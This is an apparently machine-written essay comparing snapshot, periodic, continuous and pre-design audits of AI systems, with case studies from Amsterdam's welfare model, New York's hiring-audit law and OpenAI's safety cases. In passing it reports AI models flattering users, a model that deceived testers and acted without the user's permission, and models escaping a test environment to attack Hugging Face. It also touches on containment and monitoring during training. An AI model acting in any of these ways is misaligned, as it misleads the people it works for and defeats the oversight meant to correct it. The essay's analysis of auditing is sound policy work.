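# Snapshot and continuous auditing of AI systems

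## What an audit captures and what can change after it

An AI audit is a check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports the result to someone who relies on it, such as a regulator, a customer or a city council. Most AI audits are snapshots, meaning the evidence describes the system at one date, even if the auditor repeats the audit a year later. Continuous auditing replaces these separate checks with automated measurement while the system is in use. The choice matters because many AI systems change after an audit, and its findings may no longer be true a few months later.

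Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model it built to screen welfare applications. The model gave each application a risk score, and every case above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city had resolved to audit the model rigorously for bias and decided that wrongful investigations should fall equally on residents of different backgrounds. To check this, it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged.

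The first version of the model failed. On applications from April 2021 to March 2022, it was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city's team then reweighted the training data so that past errors by non-Western applicants counted for less and those by Western applicants counted for more, which nearly closed the gap. The pilot's manager saw the result as a reason to continue.

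In the summer of 2023 the city ran Smart Check on live applications, nearly 1,600 of them by Pulitzer Center's count. Bias returned, but in the opposite direction from the first version's. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals, and women 22 percent more often than men. The city stopped the pilot in November. It last changed Smart Check's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, in September 2025. The entry has the status "out of use" and still includes the earlier finding that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process did.

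Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people overall. Past investigators had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7 percent of beneficiaries, so the threshold was probably too low. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of people flagged, but it would not obviously have removed the bias. The bias may have reversed because the new applicants differed from the old ones. The earlier test may also have been less reliable than it seemed, since the city could not later reproduce its split between training and test data, and chance can account for part of a difference in a pilot of this size. The case is therefore good evidence that a finding from one date can fail to describe later behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the model itself had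 changed.

### Kinds of audit

The usual vocabulary for the timing of AI audits comes from work on large language models. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. An ex-ante audit takes place before deployment, like Amsterdam's bias test on old applications, and an ex-post audit takes place after it, like the city's evaluation of the live pilot. An ex-ante audit can prevent harm, but it relies on a guess about the people the system will be used on.

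Mökander and colleagues divide ex-post audits into snapshot audits, which happen once or at regular intervals, and continuous audits, which follow performance over time. They observe that most existing procedures are snapshots. They argue that snapshots cannot give meaningful assurance about language models, because capabilities emerge with scale and some models keep learning from new data. They conclude that any effective procedure needs at least some continuous auditing after deployment.

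Their two reasons are not equally strong. A capability discovered after the audit in a model that has stopped learning was already there when the auditor looked, and a longer or broader audit might have found it. Learning from new data is a stronger reason because it can make a correct finding false, but they say that happens only in some cases.

Accountants have discussed continuous auditing in the stricter sense since the 1980s, and researchers have since applied the idea to AI. Software repeatedly measures the system against set criteria, and an auditor receives the results soon after the events. Continuous monitoring can use the same software, but the system's operator runs it for its own management. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for instance, recounts that after releasing an update to ChatGPT in April 2025, the company spent the next two days watching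 early usage and internal signals, then acted on what it saw. This was monitoring, and it would have become auditing if the same signals had gone to an auditor who judged them against criteria fixed beforehand.

### Reports as of a date and reports over a period

An auditor can also gather evidence over a period of time without automating anything. Accountants do this in some SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports, which service providers commission to reassure their customers. These reports cover a company's controls, the rules and procedures that keep its service in order. A Type 1 report describes the controls as of a specified date, while a Type 2 report covers a specified period, usually six to twelve months according to Wolters Kluwer (2022). *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, from the accounting firm Wolf & Company, gives a range of six to eighteen months and adds that a Type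 1 report does not assess whether the controls worked.

Suppose a company requires a second engineer to approve every change to its software. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks whether the rule existed and suited its purpose on 30 June. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks whether engineers followed the rule from January to June, and can pick changes from those months and look for the approvals. According to the US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the finished Type 2 report contains a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls operated effectively throughout the period, and the auditor's opinion, with the tests and their results.

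A Type 2 report is neither a snapshot nor a continuous audit, because its evidence spans months but reaches the reader only after the period has ended. OpenAI's reports, announced on its *Trust Portal*, cover 1 January to 30 June 2025 and 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. There is no gap between the periods, but going by those dates, a customer who asked for a report in spring 2026 would have received one whose evidence ended in June 2025.

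What an audit captures depends as much on its criteria as on its dates. OpenAI's first report covers controls for security, availability, confidentiality and privacy over a six-month period that includes the April 2025 update, which OpenAI withdrew within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter its users. An auditor could have correctly found every control in order for that period, since flattery breaches none of the four criteria. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) likewise finds that the SOC 2 criteria go some way towards covering security and privacy, but that existing criteria alone cannot cover everything an AI audit has to examine, including fairness.

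### What can change

The April 2025 update is a useful case because several parts of one product changed within a few days. The most obvious part is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. In the year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to it in ChatGPT under the same name, each with new training. After the April update, the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's tests before launch had generally looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update.

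Instructions and settings can change while the parameters stay the same. OpenAI's first remedy, late on the Sunday night, was to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's input. That reduced much of the effect before the company had restored the older version of the model. Smart Check's threshold of 0.56 was also a setting. If the city had raised it, fewer people would have faced investigation, with the same model and scores.

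Many products also have safety filters, separate programs that block certain requests or answers. A provider that loosens a filter on questions about making explosives, for example, changes what the public can get from the product without changing the model. If the auditor tested the product with the old filter, the finding describes a combination of model and filter that no longer exists.

The data and tools the model can access may also change after an audit. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user had in some cases made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. A model that searches the web will answer differently when the pages change. Ema and colleagues add databases, servers and devices to the list. They give the example of a biometric identity check, whose accuracy depends partly on the camera.

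Lastly, the users and their circumstances change. OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Amsterdam's model may have processed a different mix of applicants. Inspecting the software would not reveal these changes, because the software is the same.

Drift is change over time in a system's behaviour or in the data it receives. A change is material if it means people can no longer rely on an earlier audit finding. A finding's temporal validity is the period during which it still describes the system in use. The length of that period has to be measured, and researchers have measurements of models served under an unchanged name. The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether it is material. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the April update in advance because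 it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

### Frozen, retrained and learning systems

How long an audit finding stays valid depends largely on when the model's parameters can change. In a frozen system, they change only with a new release. User input affects the outputs but not the parameters. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples within a conversation, which looks like learning, but its parameters stay the same. An auditor who returns to a frozen system can at least confirm that the model is the same one, and then look for changes in everything around it.

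A periodically retrained system gets new parameters at each retraining and does not change in between. Ema and colleagues describe frequent retraining as normal for AI services, because accuracy declines as the data shift. After retraining, the same input can give a different output, and the accuracy measured in the audit may no longer hold. However, each new version has a release date, and the auditor can ask for notice of it.

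A system that learns in use updates its parameters from the data its own operation produces, as when a video recommendation service adjusts itself after every click. Such a system has no release date that could trigger a new audit, and the version the auditor tested may no longer exist by the time the report is written.

Discussions of such systems often involve reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system takes an action in a given situation, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action or, more often, to probabilities of actions, with π(*a* | *s*) denoting the probability of action *a* in situation *s*. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. OpenAI rates responses by several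 reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weights of those signals shape the model's behaviour. In the April update, it added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A model that a developer trains by RL and then freezes does not learn in use. GPT-4o's RL training included users' ratings in the reward, but it took place before release. A user's thumbs-up in the last week of April could not change the model that evening; at most it could enter the data for a later version. If RL continues after deployment, the policy keeps changing in whatever direction the reward favours, and the auditor has tested only one version of it. Mökander and colleagues make the same distinction for language models in general, which can learn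 while unfrozen but, once frozen, only apply what they have already learned. Whatever the training method, the auditor therefore needs to know whether the parameters still change after release, and how often.

People who accept all of this still disagree about when to assess a system. Some want independent auditors to return at fixed intervals, as financial auditors do. Others would assess the system before its design is settled, while the developer can still change it easily. Advocates of continuous auditing want software to measure the deployed system constantly and alert an auditor soon after something goes wrong. Another proposal is to conduct a new audit whenever the system changes materially, regardless of schedule. Some would place outside evaluators inside the developer, with access like an employee's, so that they can see changes as staff make them.

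## The case for independent audits at fixed intervals

Supporters of periodic audits want an outside auditor to examine an AI system on a set schedule, usually once a year, and to issue a dated report. Companies already have their accounts audited this way. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) also cites the drug industry, where the US Food and Drug Administration inspects companies regularly and publishes the results. The paper contrasts this with AI, where audits are ad hoc and nobody outside monitors them. An annual audit misses whatever happens between visits, but it would be a large improvement for a system that no outsider has ever examined.

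An auditor can test a system in depth if it does not change during the audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between information the developer discloses and experiments the auditor runs with access to the system. The auditor can use the experiments to check the disclosures, and can repeat them when a result looks odd. If the system changed partway through, the auditor could not tell whether a difference between two results came from the system or from the tests.

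Some audit work takes judgement. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than 20 measures of a machine learning system's quality, many of which contradict each other, so a developer can meet its own specification and still have chosen the wrong measure. An auditor who notices this can design a new test. Continuous monitoring software measures only what someone has programmed it to measure, and an outsider would still have to audit the software.

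The auditor also needs to be independent. Benbouzid and colleagues find that third-party audits are costly but earn more trust, while internal audits at least push developers to document their work. Manheim and colleagues think internal audits easily become a show of safety. They prefer external ones, but only if the auditors follow credible standards that the industry did not write for itself.

If every firm reports the same measure every year, readers can also compare firms with each other and with their own earlier results. A regulator can enforce an annual audit requirement by checking the date of the last audit. For example, if an employer is using a tool on 1 March 2026, the regulator checks whether it was audited in the previous twelve months. The company can budget for one audit a year, whereas continuous measurement costs money for as long as the system runs.

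Two of these advantages conflict. Benbouzid and colleagues concede that audits become harder to compare when auditors design their own tests. Lawmakers who want annual audits therefore have to choose between a fixed formula and the auditor's judgement. New York City chose a formula, and the European Union relies much more on judgement.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law covers software that employers use to screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. It applies when the software's output replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other criterion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer may not use such a tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within one year of its use. The department began enforcing the rule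 on 5 July 2023.

The employer hires an auditor who has no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must then post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 40 of the men and 38 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies use in discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The tool passes at 0.95, but if it had advanced only 30 women, the ratio would have been 0.75 and it would have failed.

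Local Law 144 has no pass mark. Under the department's guidance, employers need not act on the outcome of an audit, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes. The law was meant to work through publicity, because applicants could avoid biased employers and employers would want better tools.

The formula is easy to apply but leaves a lot out. For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth. The ratio also does not show whether the tool rejected the right people, which Amsterdam tried to measure by counting wrongful flags.

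Missing data can matter more than either of these. Suppose 25 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, it would have advanced 38 of 125 women, or 30.4 percent, and the impact ratio would be 0.76. In general, if a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants and the group of another *x* applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

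In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated these limits for the audits that employers and vendors had published under the law. They collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than it was known for. Where they could calculate the limits, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst case would require all the unknown applicants to belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

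### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers verified what they found. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

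The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered, and two firms using the same software can reach different conclusions. Of the 26 firms that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call null compliance. Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

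The published results looked good. Of 386 impact ratios in the students' reports, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a poor result, because it could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth much more than the fine for not publishing. That fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Wright and colleagues think the published results are consistent with employers withholding poor ones but do not prove that this happened.

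Gerchick and colleagues found worse results in their larger collection, where 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough for the audit to count. All the low ratios came from comparisons between racial groups or combinations of race and sex, so an audit that covered only sex would have missed them.

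The audits in the collection also fell far short of the promised comparisons. Employers may rely on data pooled from several firms that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Some auditors used artificial test data instead, and at least one generated the applicants' scores at random. Readers can learn almost nothing from such results about how a particular employer treats applicants.

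Comparing reports across years was also difficult. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier one, and some new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. Neither problem was obvious from the date on the report. Without version numbers, the researchers also could not tell whether a changed impact ratio meant that the tool had changed.

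### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. Staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, placed test calls to the city's 311 hotline and checked the department's own reviews of employers. They concluded that enforcement was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. This matters because the department relied mainly on complaints and received very few.

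The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These were not legal findings, but the gap is large, and the sample was favourable. The companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

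Researchers and the Comptroller disagree about how much the department could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the Comptroller thinks the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducted them. The department did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their annual audits, though a renewal date is among the easiest things for a regulator to check.

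The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to monitor the annual requirement and consult the city's technology office, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is a weak defence because it had barely looked for any.

Enforcement may now become stricter. The law was still in force in November 2026, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, plans for 71 more positions and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Since December 2025, New York State's human rights law has also expressly recognised claims based on a practice's discriminatory effect, even without intent. This increases the legal risk of continuing to use a tool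 after a low impact ratio, but also of publishing the ratio.

Other states have drawn on New York City's Local Law 144 without requiring bias audits. For example, Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, instead requires notices to applicants and employees, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Annual audits in the European Union and Illinois

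Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a broader task. It requires online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the act, such as assessing and reducing the risks from its recommendation algorithms, and kept any commitments it made under the act's codes of conduct.

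The act gives the auditor access to the company's data and premises. The auditor may not charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. These rules address the conflict of interest that arises whenever a company pays its own auditor, but they do not remove it, because the company still chooses whom to hire.

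The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will make them or why it will not. The company must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, though it can remove confidential information. The first reports appeared in late 2024. Unlike a New York employer, a platform has to respond to a bad result. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the act.

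An annual audit can be useful even though recommendation algorithms can change daily, because much of the European audit concerns the company's conduct. A change to the algorithm may make a finding about which videos it showed to children in June out of date, but it doesn't affect a finding that the platform assessed the risks to children before the summer and acted on the results.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits, starting in 2028, of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. No audit has taken place under it yet, so it offers no evidence about how well the approach works. These companies would be difficult to audit on any annual schedule. Manheim and colleagues note that in less than a year ChatGPT changed its underlying model and then gained the ability to take in and produce images. They expect standards written today to be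 inadequate a year later. Auditors could still examine whether staff followed the company's safety procedures throughout the year, as an accountant does for a Type 2 report, but they could say much less about a model released after the audit.

### When a year is short enough

Few of the problems with New York's annual audits came from the interval. Had the same audits been monthly, the reports would still have lacked applicants' race and sex, employers would still have decided whether the law covered them, and complaints would still have gone to the wrong agency. More frequent audits would also have missed problems that the formula does not measure. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study in which hiring tools could pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Better coverage would help with that at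 any audit interval.

The reports that reused old data are closer to a failure of timing. An audit dated 2024 that tests the same months as the previous one gives no new information about how the tool behaves, even though the employer appears to have renewed the audit. More frequent reports would not fix this either, unless the rules also limited the age of the data.

A tool that passed its audit and became biased a few months later would be evidence against an annual cycle. New York's reports cannot show how often this happened, because they do not identify the version of the tool. If an impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.78 between two years, a reader cannot tell whether the vendor changed the model, the applicants changed or the auditor used different data. The law's poor record is therefore strong evidence that an annual audit needs better data and a regulator that checks it, but almost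 no evidence about whether a year between audits is too long.

Facchini (2026) points out in *Auditing a Moving Target* that the one-year rule rests on the assumption that the system behaves much the same way throughout the year. Facchini considers this mostly true of systems that an organisation builds and runs itself, because the organisation decides when they change. It can also hold for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, if the organisation runs a copy on its own computers. A bank that trains a credit model in January and does not change it until the next January could reasonably rely on an audit from February, provided its applicants and settings stay much the same.

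The assumption is much weaker for a model that a provider runs and an organisation uses over the internet. The provider can change or replace it without involving the customer, and Facchini's repeated tests over 13 months showed that one such model's bias had changed under the same name. This affects hiring too, since most employers lease their tools from vendors. An employer could ask the vendor to keep the audited version fixed for a year, or at least to announce changes. Without such a promise, the employer relies on an assumption that only the vendor can check.

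## The case for assessing a system before its design is settled

An employer whose leased hiring tool does badly in a bias audit can only stop using the tool, complain to the vendor, or carry on and accept the legal risk. It cannot change what the vendor trained the tool to predict, or whose records the vendor used. Supporters of early assessment want auditors to examine a system while its developers are still making those choices. The auditor can then question the objective, ask for different data, object to the architecture (the way the model and the software around it fit together), or recommend against building the system.

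An audit of a finished system mostly leads to patches, warnings or withdrawal. OpenAI patched the flattering version of ChatGPT by rewriting its system prompt, which removed only part of the problem. Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check after years of work. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes press reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and would push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. By then OpenAI had paid for the training, though it hopes to reuse the base model for further RL.

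Late changes take a lot of work, partly for technical reasons. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, point out that machine learning mixes its data sources together, so engineers can hardly improve one part of a model in isolation. If a team adds older people's faces to the training data of a face recognition model, it has to retrain the model and then retest it on everyone else.

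David Collingridge described the opposite difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission that thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

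The more often auditors can foresee a problem, the less the Collingridge dilemma weakens the case for early audits. Suppose an early audit costs €30,000, and a flaw costs €10,000 to fix in the design but €200,000 after launch. Finding the flaw early saves €190,000, so the audit pays for itself on average if its chance of finding one is above 30,000 / 190,000, or about 16 percent. That seems achievable for another hiring tool, because auditors know how earlier ones failed, but it may not be for a system with new capabilities. The calculation leaves out false alarms, where an auditor stops a project that would have done good.

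Collingridge advised people to expect mistakes and prefer technologies that they can correct later. An early auditor can follow this advice without predicting anything. They can ask, for example, whether the developer will keep older versions, and whether a welfare office will still have enough trained staff to process applications if it has to switch the model off. OpenAI could undo its April 2025 update within days because it still had the previous version.

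### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that a company's own employees audit its products before launch. Outside auditors usually arrived after a system had affected people, and could often see only its outputs. Employees can also examine the training data and unfinished versions. The proposal borrows from industries where early assessment is routine. For example, US law requires makers of medical devices to have procedures for checking a design against its intended use, and to keep a file of evidence that they followed those procedures.

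The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Raji and colleagues illustrate them with an invented company whose client wants photo booths that take a picture when the customer smiles.

During scoping, the auditors establish what the system is for and whom it could harm, with little or no use of the system. The product team provides its requirements and the ethical principles it has adopted. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers the possible harms and their severity. The photo booth seems fairly harmless at this stage, since the worst likely outcome is an annoyed or excluded customer.

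In the mapping stage, the auditors work out who is building the product, interview them and review the records of earlier versions. They produce maps of the people involved and the development process, and a report on the interviews. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace, which lists the ways a design could fail and the effects of each failure. In this analysis, they identify customers whom the booth may not serve, such as autistic people who express emotion differently and people from cultures with different norms about smiling in photographs.

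During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather documents the developers should already have written. The most important are datasheets, which describe where a dataset came from and what it contains, and model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. The smile detector was trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. According to its datasheet, about 78 percent of the people in the photographs are 45 or younger. One possible misuse listed in the model card is treating a smile as proof that someone is happy.

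The auditors then try to make the system fail, using the failures they listed earlier as a guide. They record the results and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. In the example, the detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, and the booth creates a privacy risk because it collects images of faces.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles, update the list of failures and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They put all the documents in a design history file and write a summary report from it.

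The developers of the smile detector could respond by adding more people from underrepresented groups to the training data and retraining it. They could change the objective, so that the booth looks for a pose people like in photographs and makes no claim about their feelings. They could also switch the automatic shutter off by default and let customers turn it on. These changes are much cheaper before the client has installed any booths. The example also includes a privacy notice, which the company could add just as easily later.

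A second invented client wants a tool that screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, while a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues argue that choosing which error to avoid more is a question of values, so a developer should settle it before deciding what the model will optimise. They also think the company might have to cancel the project. If the audit took place after launch, the company could withdraw the tool only after it had affected families.

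Only scoping and mapping can take place before anyone has trained a model. The detector's unequal performance appeared during testing, which requires a trained version. The framework is therefore always applied before launch, but parts of it can come after the design is settled. A team that read the datasheet before training could have corrected the imbalance in the data without having to train the model twice.

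### Whether early assessments change designs

The photo booth is hypothetical, so it cannot show that early audits change designs in practice. Algorithmic impact assessments, which describe a planned system's likely effects, are a better place to look for evidence because organisations complete them for real systems. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete and publish such an assessment before using an automated decision system.

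A published assessment shows the department's final answers, but not necessarily what the assessment changed. A low risk score might mean that the questions led the designers to remove a risk, that the project was harmless from the start, or that staff had learned which answers keep the score low. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see the design from before the assessment, or compare similar projects with and without one. Research on impact assessments has mostly dealt with what they should contain and who should take part. There is little evidence that they alter objectives, data or architecture, and no reliable estimate of how often they do.

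Evidence from individual cases is mixed. Amsterdam's bias test on old applications led the city to reweight its training data, but the bias reversed in the pilot, so the new design was not clearly better.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried in DT Next, reports that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to release the models on time, and the employees say the company added no security measures. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. The employees are anonymous, but the newspaper saw the messages. If the account is accurate, the warning came early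 enough to be useful, but the employees who gave it could not delay the tests.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own proposal. Internal auditors share their employer's interests, and their work can turn into reputation management. An early audit is useful only if the auditor, or someone who listens to the auditor, can delay the project.

### Safety cases before training

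Developers of the most advanced models now face the question of early assessment before and during training, because training is expensive and can itself be dangerous. One proposed answer is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a report in which a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

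Safety cases have traditionally concerned deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested they could also inform decisions about whether to train a system. This is harder because the developer has to argue about a model that does not yet exist in its final form.

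After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI put its largest planned RL run on hold in August 2026 while it used smaller training runs and tests to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Smaller runs can reduce Collingridge's difficulty because they provide some evidence while developers can still change the large run. They help less if the larger model develops abilities that the smaller ones lacked.

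OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company hopes these documents will eventually be rigorous enough to count as safety cases. A developer continuing a run has already trained the base model and chosen the rewards, so the review would come before training ends but after many design decisions. A Chinese account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says the requirement also applies to starting a run, which would make the review earlier.

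The documentation would cover how the model is trained and contained and how its actions are monitored. For example, staff would look for training tasks that reward cheating, and the system would pause a run if nobody responded to a priority alert in time. As 卜 describes the process, another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new security flaw or similar discovery undermines the case, the company has to activate its plan to pause all affected runs. The veto gives the reviewers a power that the two employees lacked, although the reviewers still work for OpenAI.

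A developer can test only some parts of a safety case before a training run continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a plan to have checkpoints from frontier training runs attack the test environments, so that staff can find and close gaps. These attacks provide direct evidence about containment, but evidence about how the finished model will behave is weaker because the developer has to extrapolate from earlier or smaller models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. A safety case at this stage therefore depends heavily on those safeguards.

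OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can soon make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. thezvi thinks that carrying out the whole list would be a great improvement, but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of thezvi's worries is that the guidelines rely on listing risks. This raises Collingridge's difficulty again, because a list can include only the risks that someone has thought of.

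OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. This is the company's own account, and it does not show which training decisions the safety cases changed.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. It would measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, which developers often use RL to improve. If the other evaluations missed those gains too, a model could become much more capable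 during an RL run without triggering a review.

### Intentions and deployed systems

Critics can object that early audits examine what the designers intend rather than what the company later deploys, which is what affects the public. Raji and colleagues make a similar point, that designers have an idealised picture of a system before its release. Once deployed, the system may encounter data that differ from its training data, or people may use it for something else. For example, a shop could buy the smile detector and use it to measure its customers' moods, even though the early audit had identified that misuse.

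The objection is correct, but early audits are still useful because they answer different questions from later ones. An early auditor can ask whether the purpose is acceptable, whether the data cover the people the system will affect, and which errors would be worse, while a later auditor can ask whether the finished system meets its criteria for the people who actually use it. Neither audit can replace the other. Ema and colleagues also conclude that an AI service needs sound governance during its preparation and audits once it is in operation.

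Some existing procedures already combine early and later assessment. Canadian guidance tells departments to complete the impact assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch. OpenAI requires a safety review when a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before its release to outsiders. The later reviews are necessary because some properties can't be established in advance. For example, no document written before GPT-6.1 Astra was trained could have established how deceptive the finished model would be.

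An early audit can also make a later one easier. If the design history file records that the photo booth's automatic shutter should be off by default, a later auditor can check the setting in a few minutes. Without the file, the auditor could see that the shutter was on, but not that this departed from the approved design.

The objection is strongest when someone cites an early audit as evidence about the current system. The gap between design and behaviour can grow if the system continues reinforcement learning after launch. An early auditor can examine the reward the developers have chosen, but not the policies the system will later learn from it.

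## Why systems that keep learning make a dated audit unreliable

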